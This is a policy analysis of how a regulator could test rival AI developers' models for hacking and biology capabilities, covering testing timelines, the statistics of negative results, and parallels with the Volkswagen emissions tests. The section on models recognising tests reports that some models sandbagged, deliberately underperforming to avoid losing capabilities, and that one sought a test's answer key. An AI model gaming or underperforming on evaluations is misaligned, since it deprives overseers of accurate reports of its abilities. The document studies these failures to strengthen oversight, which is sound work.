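These lags are only a rough guide to how long the work took. UK AISI often gets models before launch, so the one-week lag for GPT-5.5 may leave out earlier testing. UK AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's long lag probably reflects the time needed to finish Zero Energy, since UK AISI had published a different test of that model by 28 September.

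Even a week, which is quick for an evaluation, is too slow to hold back a release. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available when UK AISI published its results on the model.

### How long each stage takes

No company or institute seems to publish how long it takes to agree on access. The closest public evidence is that weeks passed between the EU AI Office's first and second rounds of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. If one round of written questions takes weeks, agreeing on a secure connection, reserved computing and a model version without safeguards could easily take a month. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards and a dedicated contact at each company would shorten the negotiation.

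Evaluators may not have the model for long. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often got much less. Those testing Claude Sonnet 4 had a week, and Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

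With one to three weeks, evaluators can use public benchmarks and basic prompting, which often reveal only obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or rerun tests that went wrong. For AL3, the deepest level of access, Charnock and colleagues recommend more than 20 business days, because evaluators need time to use that access.

Building a test can take far longer than using it. UK AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). Diario TI reported that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, but that UK AISI's own checks missed the mistake in the router's configuration. A regulator building a test in a hurry would probably miss more mistakes.

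Testers won't always need a harder test, though. If the threshold is the ability that Mythos Preview showed in April, The Last Ones can still identify models that reach it, even though several models have now solved that test. Testers need a new one when a developer reports an ability that existing tests can't measure, as happened with Astra.

The running time depends on how many attempts the regulator can run at once. Help Net Security reported that the median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve runs of 42.6 hours, one after another, would take three weeks. UK AISI must have overlapped some of its runs of the newer model. The fastest took more than five hours and the median was 15.4, so the twelve together lasted well over 100 hours, which is more than the 96 hours in four days.

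Running tests at the same time requires copies of the simulated network and a lot of capacity from the developer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 a second, most of them presumably text that the model was rereading. Thirty simultaneous runs would need about 40,000 tokens a second. These medians come from models that succeeded. A failing model may keep going until it reaches its limit, so weak models could take longer to test than strong ones.

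UK AISI published its Zero Energy results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the work after a test is reading what the model did, since a success might come from cheating and a failure from a software fault. In October, UK AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely, but a person still has to check the interpretation. Biology tests take longer. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Some of the time between must have been spent writing a paper, which a regulator could skip.

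No one has measured how long it would take to hear the developer's side, because no developer has yet faced a halt based on such a test. This stage could still add time. For example, a developer with a copy of the records might have spotted the router mistake, and a regulator that accepted the objection would have had to fix the network and run the test again.

### A schedule for five developers

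The table shows how many weeks a regulator would need to test five developers' models for both hacking and biology, assuming it had enough staff to work on all five developers at once. The ready-made tests are a cyber range and question sets about biology. The other columns cover a cyber range the regulator has to build and a laboratory trial it has to recruit people for.

| Stage | Ready-made tests, both domains | New cyber range | New biology trial |
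| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securing access | 1 | 4, while building | 4, while recruiting |
| Building or recruiting | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Running | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Analysing | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Hearing the developers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 31 | 35 |

The estimate of 22 weeks for building comes from Zero Energy, and the three weeks for analysis are based on the 18 days after the Zero Energy tests. The four weeks for running the tests come from the Code of Practice, and the 13 weeks for a trial come from Hong and colleagues. The other figures are guesses. The one week for access assumes that contracts and connections already exist, and eight weeks for analysing a trial is optimistic.

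If the regulator has different staff for each domain, hacking and biology can be tested at the same time, and the whole process would take about ten weeks with ready-made tests or eight months without them. If a single hacking team tested the developers one at a time, running the tests would take 20 weeks instead of four, and the total with ready-made tests would grow from ten weeks to 26.

Computing can limit testing as much as staffing can. In the earlier example, testing one model against a fixed success rate took about 33 attempts, so testing one from each of five developers would take about 165. At 42.6 hours per attempt, that would take about 29 days with ten copies of the network, or about a week with 50. The four-week allowance is therefore tight with ten copies, even without time to improve a harness.

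Some of the work must be done in sequence, however much money the regulator has. To draw out a model's abilities, a tester watches an attempt fail, changes something and tries again. If each attempt takes 42.6 hours, four weeks of continuous running allows only about 15 attempts. Charnock and colleagues assume a constant number of testers when they recommend more time, so the extra weeks also add expert hours. Hiring more testers would replace some of those weeks but wouldn't shorten any single attempt.

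The table doesn't show a bigger problem with the biology trial, the number of people it would need. By the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling of the completion rate would require about 318 people per group. Five models and one group without AI would need about 1,900 people, more than 12 times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If the regulator could handle only 153 people at a time, and each round lasted three months, the trial would take more than three years. The regulator couldn't reuse participants to test another model, because they would no longer be novices.

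Any pause that a government is likely to impose would therefore be too short to compare rival models directly in the laboratory for biology. The regulator would have to rely on question sets and expert panels, despite their weaknesses, or on a smaller trial that measures the help available from all the leading models together.

### The models change while the tests run

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. In May, it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and that it couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

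| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 10 weeks | Growth over 35 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 22% | 2 times as long |
| 4.7 months | 40% | 3.3 times as long |

These are extrapolations, and UK AISI warns that its fitted curve isn't a prediction. It later found that raising the token limit also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. But UK AISI kept revising its forecasts of hacking ability upwards during 2026 and progress was still faster than forecast, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026), an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare.

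UK AISI spent five months building a new test, Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, which solved it, came out five months after a model first finished The Last Ones, so the models improved about as fast as UK AISI could build a test to challenge them.

New releases are a more immediate problem. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. At the 2023 pace, a ten-week testing schedule would have ended more than three months before the next release. At the 2026 pace, a typical leading developer would release at least one new model before the regulator finished ten weeks of testing, and about five over 35 weeks.

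The regulator can't avoid this by testing only unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a lot during the 20 business days before release, so evaluators may test a version too different from the one customers get. A stronger version can also arrive after the results are out, as the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did.

A late result can still be useful. If the regulator finds that a rival's July model could carry out the attack, the rival's September model almost certainly can too, unless the developer deliberately removed the ability. Delay matters more when the result clears a developer, because the developer may have already replaced the tested model. Retesting should be quicker, since the contracts, network and scoring rules carry over. Testing one more model might take a few days, and analysing the results a couple of weeks.

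### Would 30 days be enough?

R&D World reported that under June's executive order, American developers can choose to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days, down from 90.

Thirty days is about the same as the Code of Practice's 20 business days, so it is a reasonable period for running existing tests. It leaves no time for analysis or for hearing from the developer, which take five more weeks in the schedule above. The original 90 days would have covered the whole ten-week schedule and left about three weeks to repeat a test that went wrong, but even that would not have been long enough to build a cyber range.

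The window also starts at the wrong time for a shared rule. It is counted back from when a developer plans to share its model, but another company could be found to have crossed the threshold at any point in that model's development. A regulator would need the window to start when it requests the model, with extra time if the developer is slow to provide it.

### Ways to go faster

Building the tests before anyone reports a threshold finding would save the most time. It would cut 22 weeks from the cyber schedule and perhaps 12 from the biology trial, if the regulator kept approved plans, laboratory space and a list of volunteers ready. The regulator could also run the biology trial's no-AI group in advance, although those results would become outdated as ordinary websites and search engines improved.

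Tests prepared in advance can be the wrong ones. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reported. Several tests at different levels would be safer than one very hard test, but they cost more to maintain. Each test also has to stay secret, and one stored for a year has more time to leak.

The regulator could also buy tests. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-to-use scenarios and the ability to run several at once. This is the vendor's own claim, although the company did help UK AISI build its ranges. Developers could presumably buy the same scenarios and train their models on them, so a high score might reflect practice as much as ability. The regulator would therefore want custom versions, which take longer.

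Standing access could save about three weeks when a test already exists. UK AISI's four days with the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra would hardly have been possible if it had started negotiating in November. Charnock and colleagues think deeper access, such as seeing a model's word probabilities or getting fuller information from the developer, can partly make up for a short testing period. They caution that evaluators in a hurry may not have time to use the extra information. A regulator that relies on early access may also test a weaker version than the one released.

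Cutting each attempt short is probably the worst way to save time, though it is the most tempting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, with a median time of 15.4 hours, so a tester who stopped every run at 15.4 hours would have recorded about six successes instead of twelve. The same limit would have affected GPT-6 Astra much more, since its median was 42.6 hours, and an even slower model might have looked unable to do the task at all.

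Stopping the whole test early is more defensible, provided the regulator sets the stopping rule beforehand. Repeatedly checking the results and stopping as soon as they look significant makes false alarms more likely. With an ordinary 5% significance test and five evenly spaced checks, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%.

Evaluators usually give every task the same number of attempts, even after the answer is clear. UK AISI's optstop tool instead stops testing when an estimate is precise or stable enough, whether that estimate is high or low. AISI's *Optimal stopping* gives shorter release cycles as one reason for building the tool. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that updates its estimates as results arrive and makes further attempts where uncertainty is still high. The method's hierarchical model lets results on some tasks inform the estimates for others.

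*Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts in a representative evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts each. That would leave between 60 and 860 of the original 2,000. Sixty attempts can't cover 200 tasks, so at that extreme the estimates for most tasks must come from the model's results on others. This is fine for an average score but riskier if the danger lies in one unusual task that the model is good at. The method is more cautious with weak models, where rare successes matter most, so it would save the least testing on the firms that the regulator is trying to clear.

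The same is true of the simpler rule in the earlier example, where a company had to show 29 failures in a row to be cleared. The regulator can stop at the first success without making the test less reliable, because the company can no longer pass. Testing a model that succeeds 30% of the time would take only about three attempts on average, while testing one that can't do the task would take all 29.

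For long attacks, however, stopping early saves computing more than time. Three attempts of 42.6 hours, one after another, take more than five days. Running all 29 at once would take about two days if most runs were close to the median, and longer if some took much more time. A regulator short of time should run them together and accept the wasted computing, provided that the developer can supply the capacity. Optstop is more useful for large sets of short tasks, where results arrive quickly enough to guide the next batch.

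The regulator could also shorten the queue by giving all five developers a quick test first, roughly as UK AISI and CAISI did in their week with Kimi K3. If two of the five scored far above the threshold, the regulator could send them straight to the hearing and spend its four weeks on the other three. A low score would be much weaker evidence than a high one, because one week is too short to find out whether a better harness would have raised the score.

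## Can a finding that a rival lacks the capability be trusted?

A model that fails a test may still have the capability. The runs may have been too few or too short, the tasks may have called for the wrong skill, the developer may have supplied a weaker version, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Success is stronger evidence, since a model that completes a simulated attack without cheating has shown it can do so, even if it fails later attempts.

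Companies nonetheless publish findings that their models lack a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models it covers as High in hacking and biology, but states that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement. A regulator that cleared a rival would be making the same kind of claim about a company with a lot of money at stake in the result.

### How little ten failures rule out

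Suppose a model succeeds in a fraction *r* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

A model that succeeds one time in ten will therefore fail all ten runs of a test 35% of the time. To find the highest success rate that a run of failures leaves open, set that chance at 5% and solve for *r*:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 26%.

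| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate fails every time | Chance that a model with a 2% success rate fails every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 82% |
| 41 | 7% | 1.3% | 44% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 13% |
| 299 | 1% | close to zero | 0.2% |

The same formula gives the number of tries an attacker needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Ten failed runs therefore rule out only models that would almost certainly give an attacker a success within ten tries. Attackers may have many more tries than that. If a model succeeds on 2% of tries, an attacker with 100 tries has an 87% chance of at least one success, but the model has an 82% chance of failing all ten runs of a test.

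Kimi K3 failed all 41 ExploitBench tasks, which limits its success rate to about 7%, but only on similar tasks, since all 41 involve flaws in one browser engine. In the same assessment, by UK AISI and CAISI, the model completed another test, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate there is 10%, the assessors had a 35% chance of seeing it fail all ten attempts, and they would then have seen no success in either test.

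### Short runs, wrong skills and old versions

Extra attempts don't help much if each one is too short. The model in UK AISI's illustration succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. It would fail ten runs in a row 60% of the time at the shorter length, but only 3% of the time at the longer one.

A test can also measure the wrong skill. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Google reasoned that this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these. An outside review by Barrett and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly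 on Google's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

They also doubted that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure depended on concealment, so if a model could do severe harm by a similar route, even a perfect test of stealth would clear a dangerous model.

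Hacking tests can miss capabilities in the same way. Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower cyber range in April, but a newer checkpoint completed it in May. A regulator that had taken the April failure as proof of inability would have been wrong by then, even though nobody had misled it.

Outside evaluators often test unfinished versions of a model. The system-card evaluations listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page include tests of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4. A near-final version may be adequate for Apollo's tests for deception, but a company facing a halt could hand over the snapshot from before the last round of training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final checkpoint and the version without safety restrictions, and a regulator should insist on at least the same access.

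### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real users, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each closed-model family, the newest model did best.

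That experiment measures what a model can recognise when asked. Other figures come from observing models during tests and counting the runs in which they seemed to suspect they were being tested. The table uses rates that Li and colleagues collected for the two oldest models, Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview as reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and figures from OpenAI's Astra system card.

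| Model | Setting | Runs with signs that the model suspected a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's deception tests, 2025 | up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's checks during training, 2025 | from 20% early on to 80% later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behaviour tests, 2026 | about 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort, 2026 | 27.7% |
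| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort, 2026 | 41.1% (50.6% at maximum effort) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work, based on real tasks, 2026 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work, based on real tasks, 2026 | 9.6% |

The rows use different tests and ways of counting, so only those that share a setting can be compared directly. In both of those comparisons, the newer model suspected a test more often. In the simulated coding work, realistic tasks lowered the rate a great deal but not to zero. Most of these counts are minimums because they rely on what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5's rates of test recognition were "significant, and not always verbalized".

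A model that recognises a test does not necessarily do worse on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between their compliance when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't, and another which found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. Models also seem to be more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability, which is mildly reassuring for a regulator that mainly tests ability. Recognising a test can even raise a model's score, since the model may look for the answer key, as Sol did.

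AI models have deliberately underperformed in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged when it helped their goals, and in September 2025 it found evidence of sandbagging in the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3, and instructions that gave it a strong goal made a significant difference. Apollo built these scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that sandbagging is possible but not how common it is in an ordinary hacking test.

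In March 2026, Apollo reported low rates for GPT-5.4, similar to those of two earlier models. In one of its tests of Sol, the model was completely wrong about what the test was measuring in about 70% of samples, according to the trade publication Forkast. A model that misjudges what tests measure can't reliably pick which ones to fail on purpose. That is some reassurance for now, but later models may be better at recognizing what a test measures.

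Testers are not good at detecting models that hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second group tried to work out which. After up to 160 hours of work, the second group classified only one model correctly, because it missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three others. After up to 80 more hours with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly worse than random guessing would do on average.

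The exercise had one team of testers, and colleagues had built the models to fool them. Taylor and colleagues say this setup is closest to the case of a malicious developer and may be harder than catching a model that learned by accident to underperform. A regulator enforcing a halt has to worry about malicious developers, but also about honest ones, because a clumsy attempt to remove dangerous knowledge or train out refusals can accidentally produce a model that underperforms.

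Faced with such doubt, evaluators can decline to draw a conclusion. Apollo had three days with Astra and said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often suspected it was being tested. It gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator, however, has to decide whether the company may go on selling its model.

### From a negative result to a probability

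Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival has the capability. Its test catches 70% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 such cases, 60 models would have the capability, and the test would catch 42 and miss 18. Of the other 40, it would flag 2 and pass 38. That makes 56 negative results, and 18 of them would be wrong:

*P*(capable, given a negative result) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.56 ≈ 32%

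A positive result would raise the chance that the rival has the capability from 60% to about 95%. It would multiply the odds by 14, while a negative result would divide them by only about 3, even though the test is right far more often than it is wrong.

A 32% chance is still well above the 9% cutoff from the earlier example, in which missing a capable model does ten times as much harm as wrongly restricting a firm. The regulator should therefore restrict this firm despite the negative result. A single test would have to catch about 94% of capable models to clear a firm with this starting probability, and nobody has shown that any existing test does.

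The starting probability matters as much as the test. If the regulator had thought there was only a 20% chance that the rival had the capability, the same negative result would lower it to about 7%, and the regulator would clear the firm. It would do so for any starting estimate below about 24%, so two regulators could watch the same failed runs and reach opposite decisions. Starting beliefs already affect informal judgments in a similar way. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, agreed with the conclusion of a report on Mythos Preview's alignment "substantially on priors", while calling the experimental evidence that the model couldn't evade monitoring fairly weak. The model had plausibly recognised the tests, and the testers had plausibly not drawn out its full ability. A regulator should write down its starting estimate, and its reasons, before it sees a result.

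### What makes absence more credible

A finding that a model lacks a capability is easier to trust when the model fails by a wide margin than when it nearly succeeds, and a pass-or-fail score hides the difference. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, and the best models reached 28.5. That gap is more informative than a count of completed attacks, because better prompts or luck could plausibly take a model from step 30 to the end but are unlikely to take it there from step 11. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, treats conservative thresholds as a partial remedy for weak elicitation.

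Choosing the margin means deciding how much risk to accept. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Wider margins also flag more harmless firms. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, lists more precise measurement of risk as an open problem, partly because it would reduce the need for large margins.

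Negative results from several teams are stronger evidence than one team's if the teams' mistakes are independent. In the worked example, one negative result left a 32% chance that the rival was capable. A negative result from a second independent team with an equally good test would lower that chance to 13%, and a third would lower it to about 4.5%, which is enough to clear the firm. But teams tend to share blind spots. Suppose half of the missed models, or 15% of the capable ones, would get past any team because the teams all use similar tasks. Three negative results would then still leave a chance of about 21%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks Google's argument about Gemini, lists this among the argument's weaknesses, since two of the supporting claims rest on the same kind of stand-in test. A second team should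 choose its own tasks and harness, because rerunning the first team's test mostly repeats its errors.

Failure after further training is probably the best single piece of evidence that a model lacks the capability. In the UK AISI exercise, training on one correct worked example of the task restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding ability. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so the testers could not use improvement to tell which models had been hiding it. This hardly matters to a regulator, who wants to know what the model can do and can use the higher score without deciding why the lower one was low.

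Models that researchers trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform deliberately without having been trained to. Training on different tasks from the ones in question did not work in the exercise, and a regulator may have no worked example of the attack it is worried about. The inference also assumes that ability grows gradually. *Safety case template for frontier AI* argues that a model could not keep underperforming after this kind of training without a sudden, large jump in ability, and suggests watching the trend across a developer's models for such jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were jumps of roughly that kind, so the trend supports the inference less than it did in 2024.

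### Can a developer prove that its model is harmless?

The developer knows more about its model than any tester, so a regulator could ask it to argue that the model lacks the capability. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An inability argument is a safety case based on what the system can't do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases for AI would take this form, because companies' frameworks already amount to a claim that a model hasn't crossed certain thresholds. It also predicted that this approach would eventually stop working, because models that keep improving will cross those thresholds.

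Such arguments also rely mostly on test results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a developer could in theory argue from an understanding of how the system works. The closest thing to that at present is a tested record of what the developer filtered out of the training data. Such a record would be much less useful for hacking than for biology, because hacking ability seems to improve along with ordinary programming ability.

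Critics have faulted the one prominent example. Barrett and colleagues found no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not deliberately underperformed. They also noted that safety-critical industries don't accept tests of a system's outward behaviour as sufficient on their own for decisions with such high stakes. They objected that the argument relied on the absence of certain skills, several of which Google was actively trying to improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adds that the comparison with human performance was noisy and reversed on two of five tasks.

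*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that many of the objections would defeat an inability argument on its own, and sees a strong case for dropping that argument and relying on safeguards. That is sound advice for a company deciding whether to use its own model, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which companies a shared rule covers. A company that argues "our model could do this, but our controls prevent it" has conceded that the model has the capability. Its controls would matter later, when the regulator decides what the company must do.

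The critics may also be asking for too much. Google published an argument that outsiders could scrutinize, which few companies have done, and it never claimed to have settled the question. A regulator could treat a developer's inability argument as a list of claims to try to refute, and clear the company only if it could not refute them. This would take considerable work. Barrett and colleagues' review took six people about four person-months in total, with little contact with Google and only one round of comments. At that rate, reviewing five rivals would take about 20 person-months.

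### Who bears the doubt?

If a negative result often leaves a 32% chance that the model has the capability, many cases will depend on how the regulator handles doubt. It could restrict a firm only when there is proof that its model has the capability, or presume that leading rivals' models have it until the firms show otherwise. It could also temporarily halt those rivals while it tests their models, and give those that pass a clearance that expires.

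Requiring proof protects companies from official mistakes and stops a developer from slowing its competitors just by reporting its own finding. It also forces the government to build good tests. The US suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, apparently over a single jailbreak, illustrates the risk of acting on weaker evidence.

In the 100 cases above, a regulator that restricted only the firms with positive results would leave 18 capable models unrestricted and restrict 2 harmless firms. If restricting a harmless firm does 1 unit of harm and missing a capable model does 10, the total harm is 182 units. Restricting all 100 firms would do 40 units of harm, because 40 of them are harmless. With this test, requiring proof of capability before restricting a firm is the better policy only if missing a capable model does less than about 2.1 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a firm.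 Requiring proof also rewards a company for making its model hard to test.

Presuming that a model has the capability reverses that incentive, and it has precedents. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more computing than a set threshold have high-impact capabilities, but lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. Anthropic's precautionary treatment of Claude Opus 4 followed similar logic. In a safety case, too, the developer generally has to make the argument and the reviewer looks for flaws in it.

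The strongest objection to the presumption comes from critics of inability arguments. If no tests can show that a leading model lacks an ability, no company can rebut the presumption, and the rule halts everyone. A presumption is fair only if the regulator says in advance what would defeat it, for instance negative results from three teams using different tasks, with one team testing the model after further training. In the worked example, if the teams' errors are independent, that standard would clear about 34 of the 40 harmless firms and let through fewer than 2 capable models, for a total cost of about 22 units. A rule requiring proof of capability would bind exactly the same firms if it accepted one positive result from the three teams as proof. The choice of default therefore matters most while the tests are weak or the company is slow to cooperate. Limiting the presumption to firms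 with a starting chance of capability above about 24% would spare smaller firms the expense of rebutting it.

A temporary hold limits the harm while the regulator finds out. The June suspension became one more or less by accident. Riegler and colleagues recount that the US government lifted it on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing it, once CAISI researchers had tested Anthropic's safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". The government attached conditions about detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. So a government can suspend a leading model, run tests and allow its release again within a month. But CAISI was testing safeguards, a narrower job than showing that a model lacks an ability, and it dealt with only one company.

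A hold on releases while five rivals are tested would last about ten weeks, even with ready-made tests. If the burden of a restriction grows steadily with time, that is about a fifth of the burden of a year's halt, and it would also fall on every firm whose models are harmless. Like any limit on releases, the hold would not cover internal use or models whose weights were already public. Temporary measures also tend to last longer than intended. The law would need to say what happens if the deadline passes before the tests are finished. If the hold lapses, a company gains by stalling, and if it continues, the regulator has no reason to hurry. It would be sensible to extend the hold only for delays that the company caused.

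A finding that a model lacks a capability should also expire, because it covers only one version of the model on one date. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that Mythos Preview shows the limits of testing before release, and wants control to rely more on staged release, live monitoring and "recurrent authorization". Barrett and colleagues want every safety case to state how long it stays valid and what observation would invalidate it. Google's practice was looser. If a model stayed below an early-warning level, the company assumed that any model it built before the next scheduled test would stay below the critical level.

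The margin could set the expiry date. Using UK AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months,

months until the threshold = 4.7 × log₂(threshold / measured level)

A firm whose model handles tasks half as long as the threshold would get a clearance lasting 4.7 months. At three-quarters of the threshold, the clearance would last about two months, barely longer than the typical 49 days between a leading developer's releases. Progress in spring 2026 was faster than the trend behind these figures, so a cautious regulator might halve them. The regulator would also need to cancel a clearance early if the developer released a stronger model, or if outsiders got the cleared model to do something the testers could not get it to do.

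Short clearances mean that companies near the threshold would be in testing almost continuously, and customers could not count on a product that might disappear in two months. These companies might find it easier to accept the shared rule's safeguards than to prove every few weeks that they don't need them. Companies far below the threshold would be little affected, since a model at an eighth of the threshold would be clear for more than a year.

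## What did regulators find when they tested other firms' cars and drugs after one firm's product failed?

Car and drug regulators have had to judge a whole group of products after one company's product failed. In September 2015 the US government caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests, and authorities in several countries tested other companies' diesel cars for similar cheating. The European regulators did this testing before they acted. In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide what to do about similar drugs. It acted on the whole group, though it had good evidence about only some of the drugs.

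### How the car testers changed the test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's health. In 2015 a new car model in the European Union had to meet a NOx limit in one laboratory test, in which a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected such tests and switched on certain emissions controls only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of this on 18 September (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

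A week later the EPA told all carmakers that it might test any vehicle under conditions likely in normal driving, according to Fortune (2015). California's air regulator, CARB, sent a similar letter. The American results then came out mostly through cases against particular companies, while Britain and Germany each published a survey of the market.

The British tests, which the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016) describes, covered 37 popular diesel models. About half met the Euro 5 standard and half the stricter Euro 6. The department took the cars from hire fleets so that no manufacturer could prepare them. Each car went through:

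- the official laboratory test, starting with a cold engine
- the same test with a warm engine, then twice in a row, then with the fast section first
- the same pattern of speeds on a test track, and again 10% faster
- about an hour and a half on public roads in normal traffic, with portable measuring equipment on board.

Each change removed a cue the software might use to recognise a test. Reversing the order would expose software that detected the pattern of speeds, and testing on a track would expose software that detected the rollers.

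The testers first tried the method on Skodas (a Volkswagen Group brand) that Volkswagen had identified as having the software. Emissions were low in the usual order and much higher in the reversed one, so the method could detect at least one known cheat.

Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, made 56 measurements on 53 models, also using altered test cycles and road tests, according to the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Prüfkompetenzen des Kraftfahrt-Bundesamts im Zusammenhang mit Kraftfahrzeugemissionen*, 2016). The German government told MPs in written answers that it had designed these tests specifically to find software like Volkswagen's (Bundestag, *Offene Fragen nach dem Bericht der Untersuchungskommission „Volkswagen“*, 2016). It added that the KBA had previously had no legal basis for precautionary road tests, and that it could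 use only the standard test when approving a model.

The two countries published their results on 21 and 22 April 2016, about 31 weeks after the EPA's accusation. According to Autocar's *UK government confirms VW as only car maker to use emissions cheat*, the British tests cost £1 million, which is about £27,000 a model.

### No second Volkswagen, but high emissions almost everywhere

Neither country found software like Volkswagen's in other companies' cars. But in the British road tests, average emissions were more than six times the legal limit for both generations of car.

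| Test | Euro 5 cars (limit 180 mg/km) | Euro 6 cars (limit 80 mg/km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official laboratory test, cold engine | All within the limit, allowing 5% for wear | Average 41 |
| Laboratory, warm engine | Average 21% above the limit | Average 78 |
| Track, warm engine | Over 5 times the warm laboratory result | About 4.5 times the warm laboratory result |
| Public road | Average 1,135 | Average 500 |

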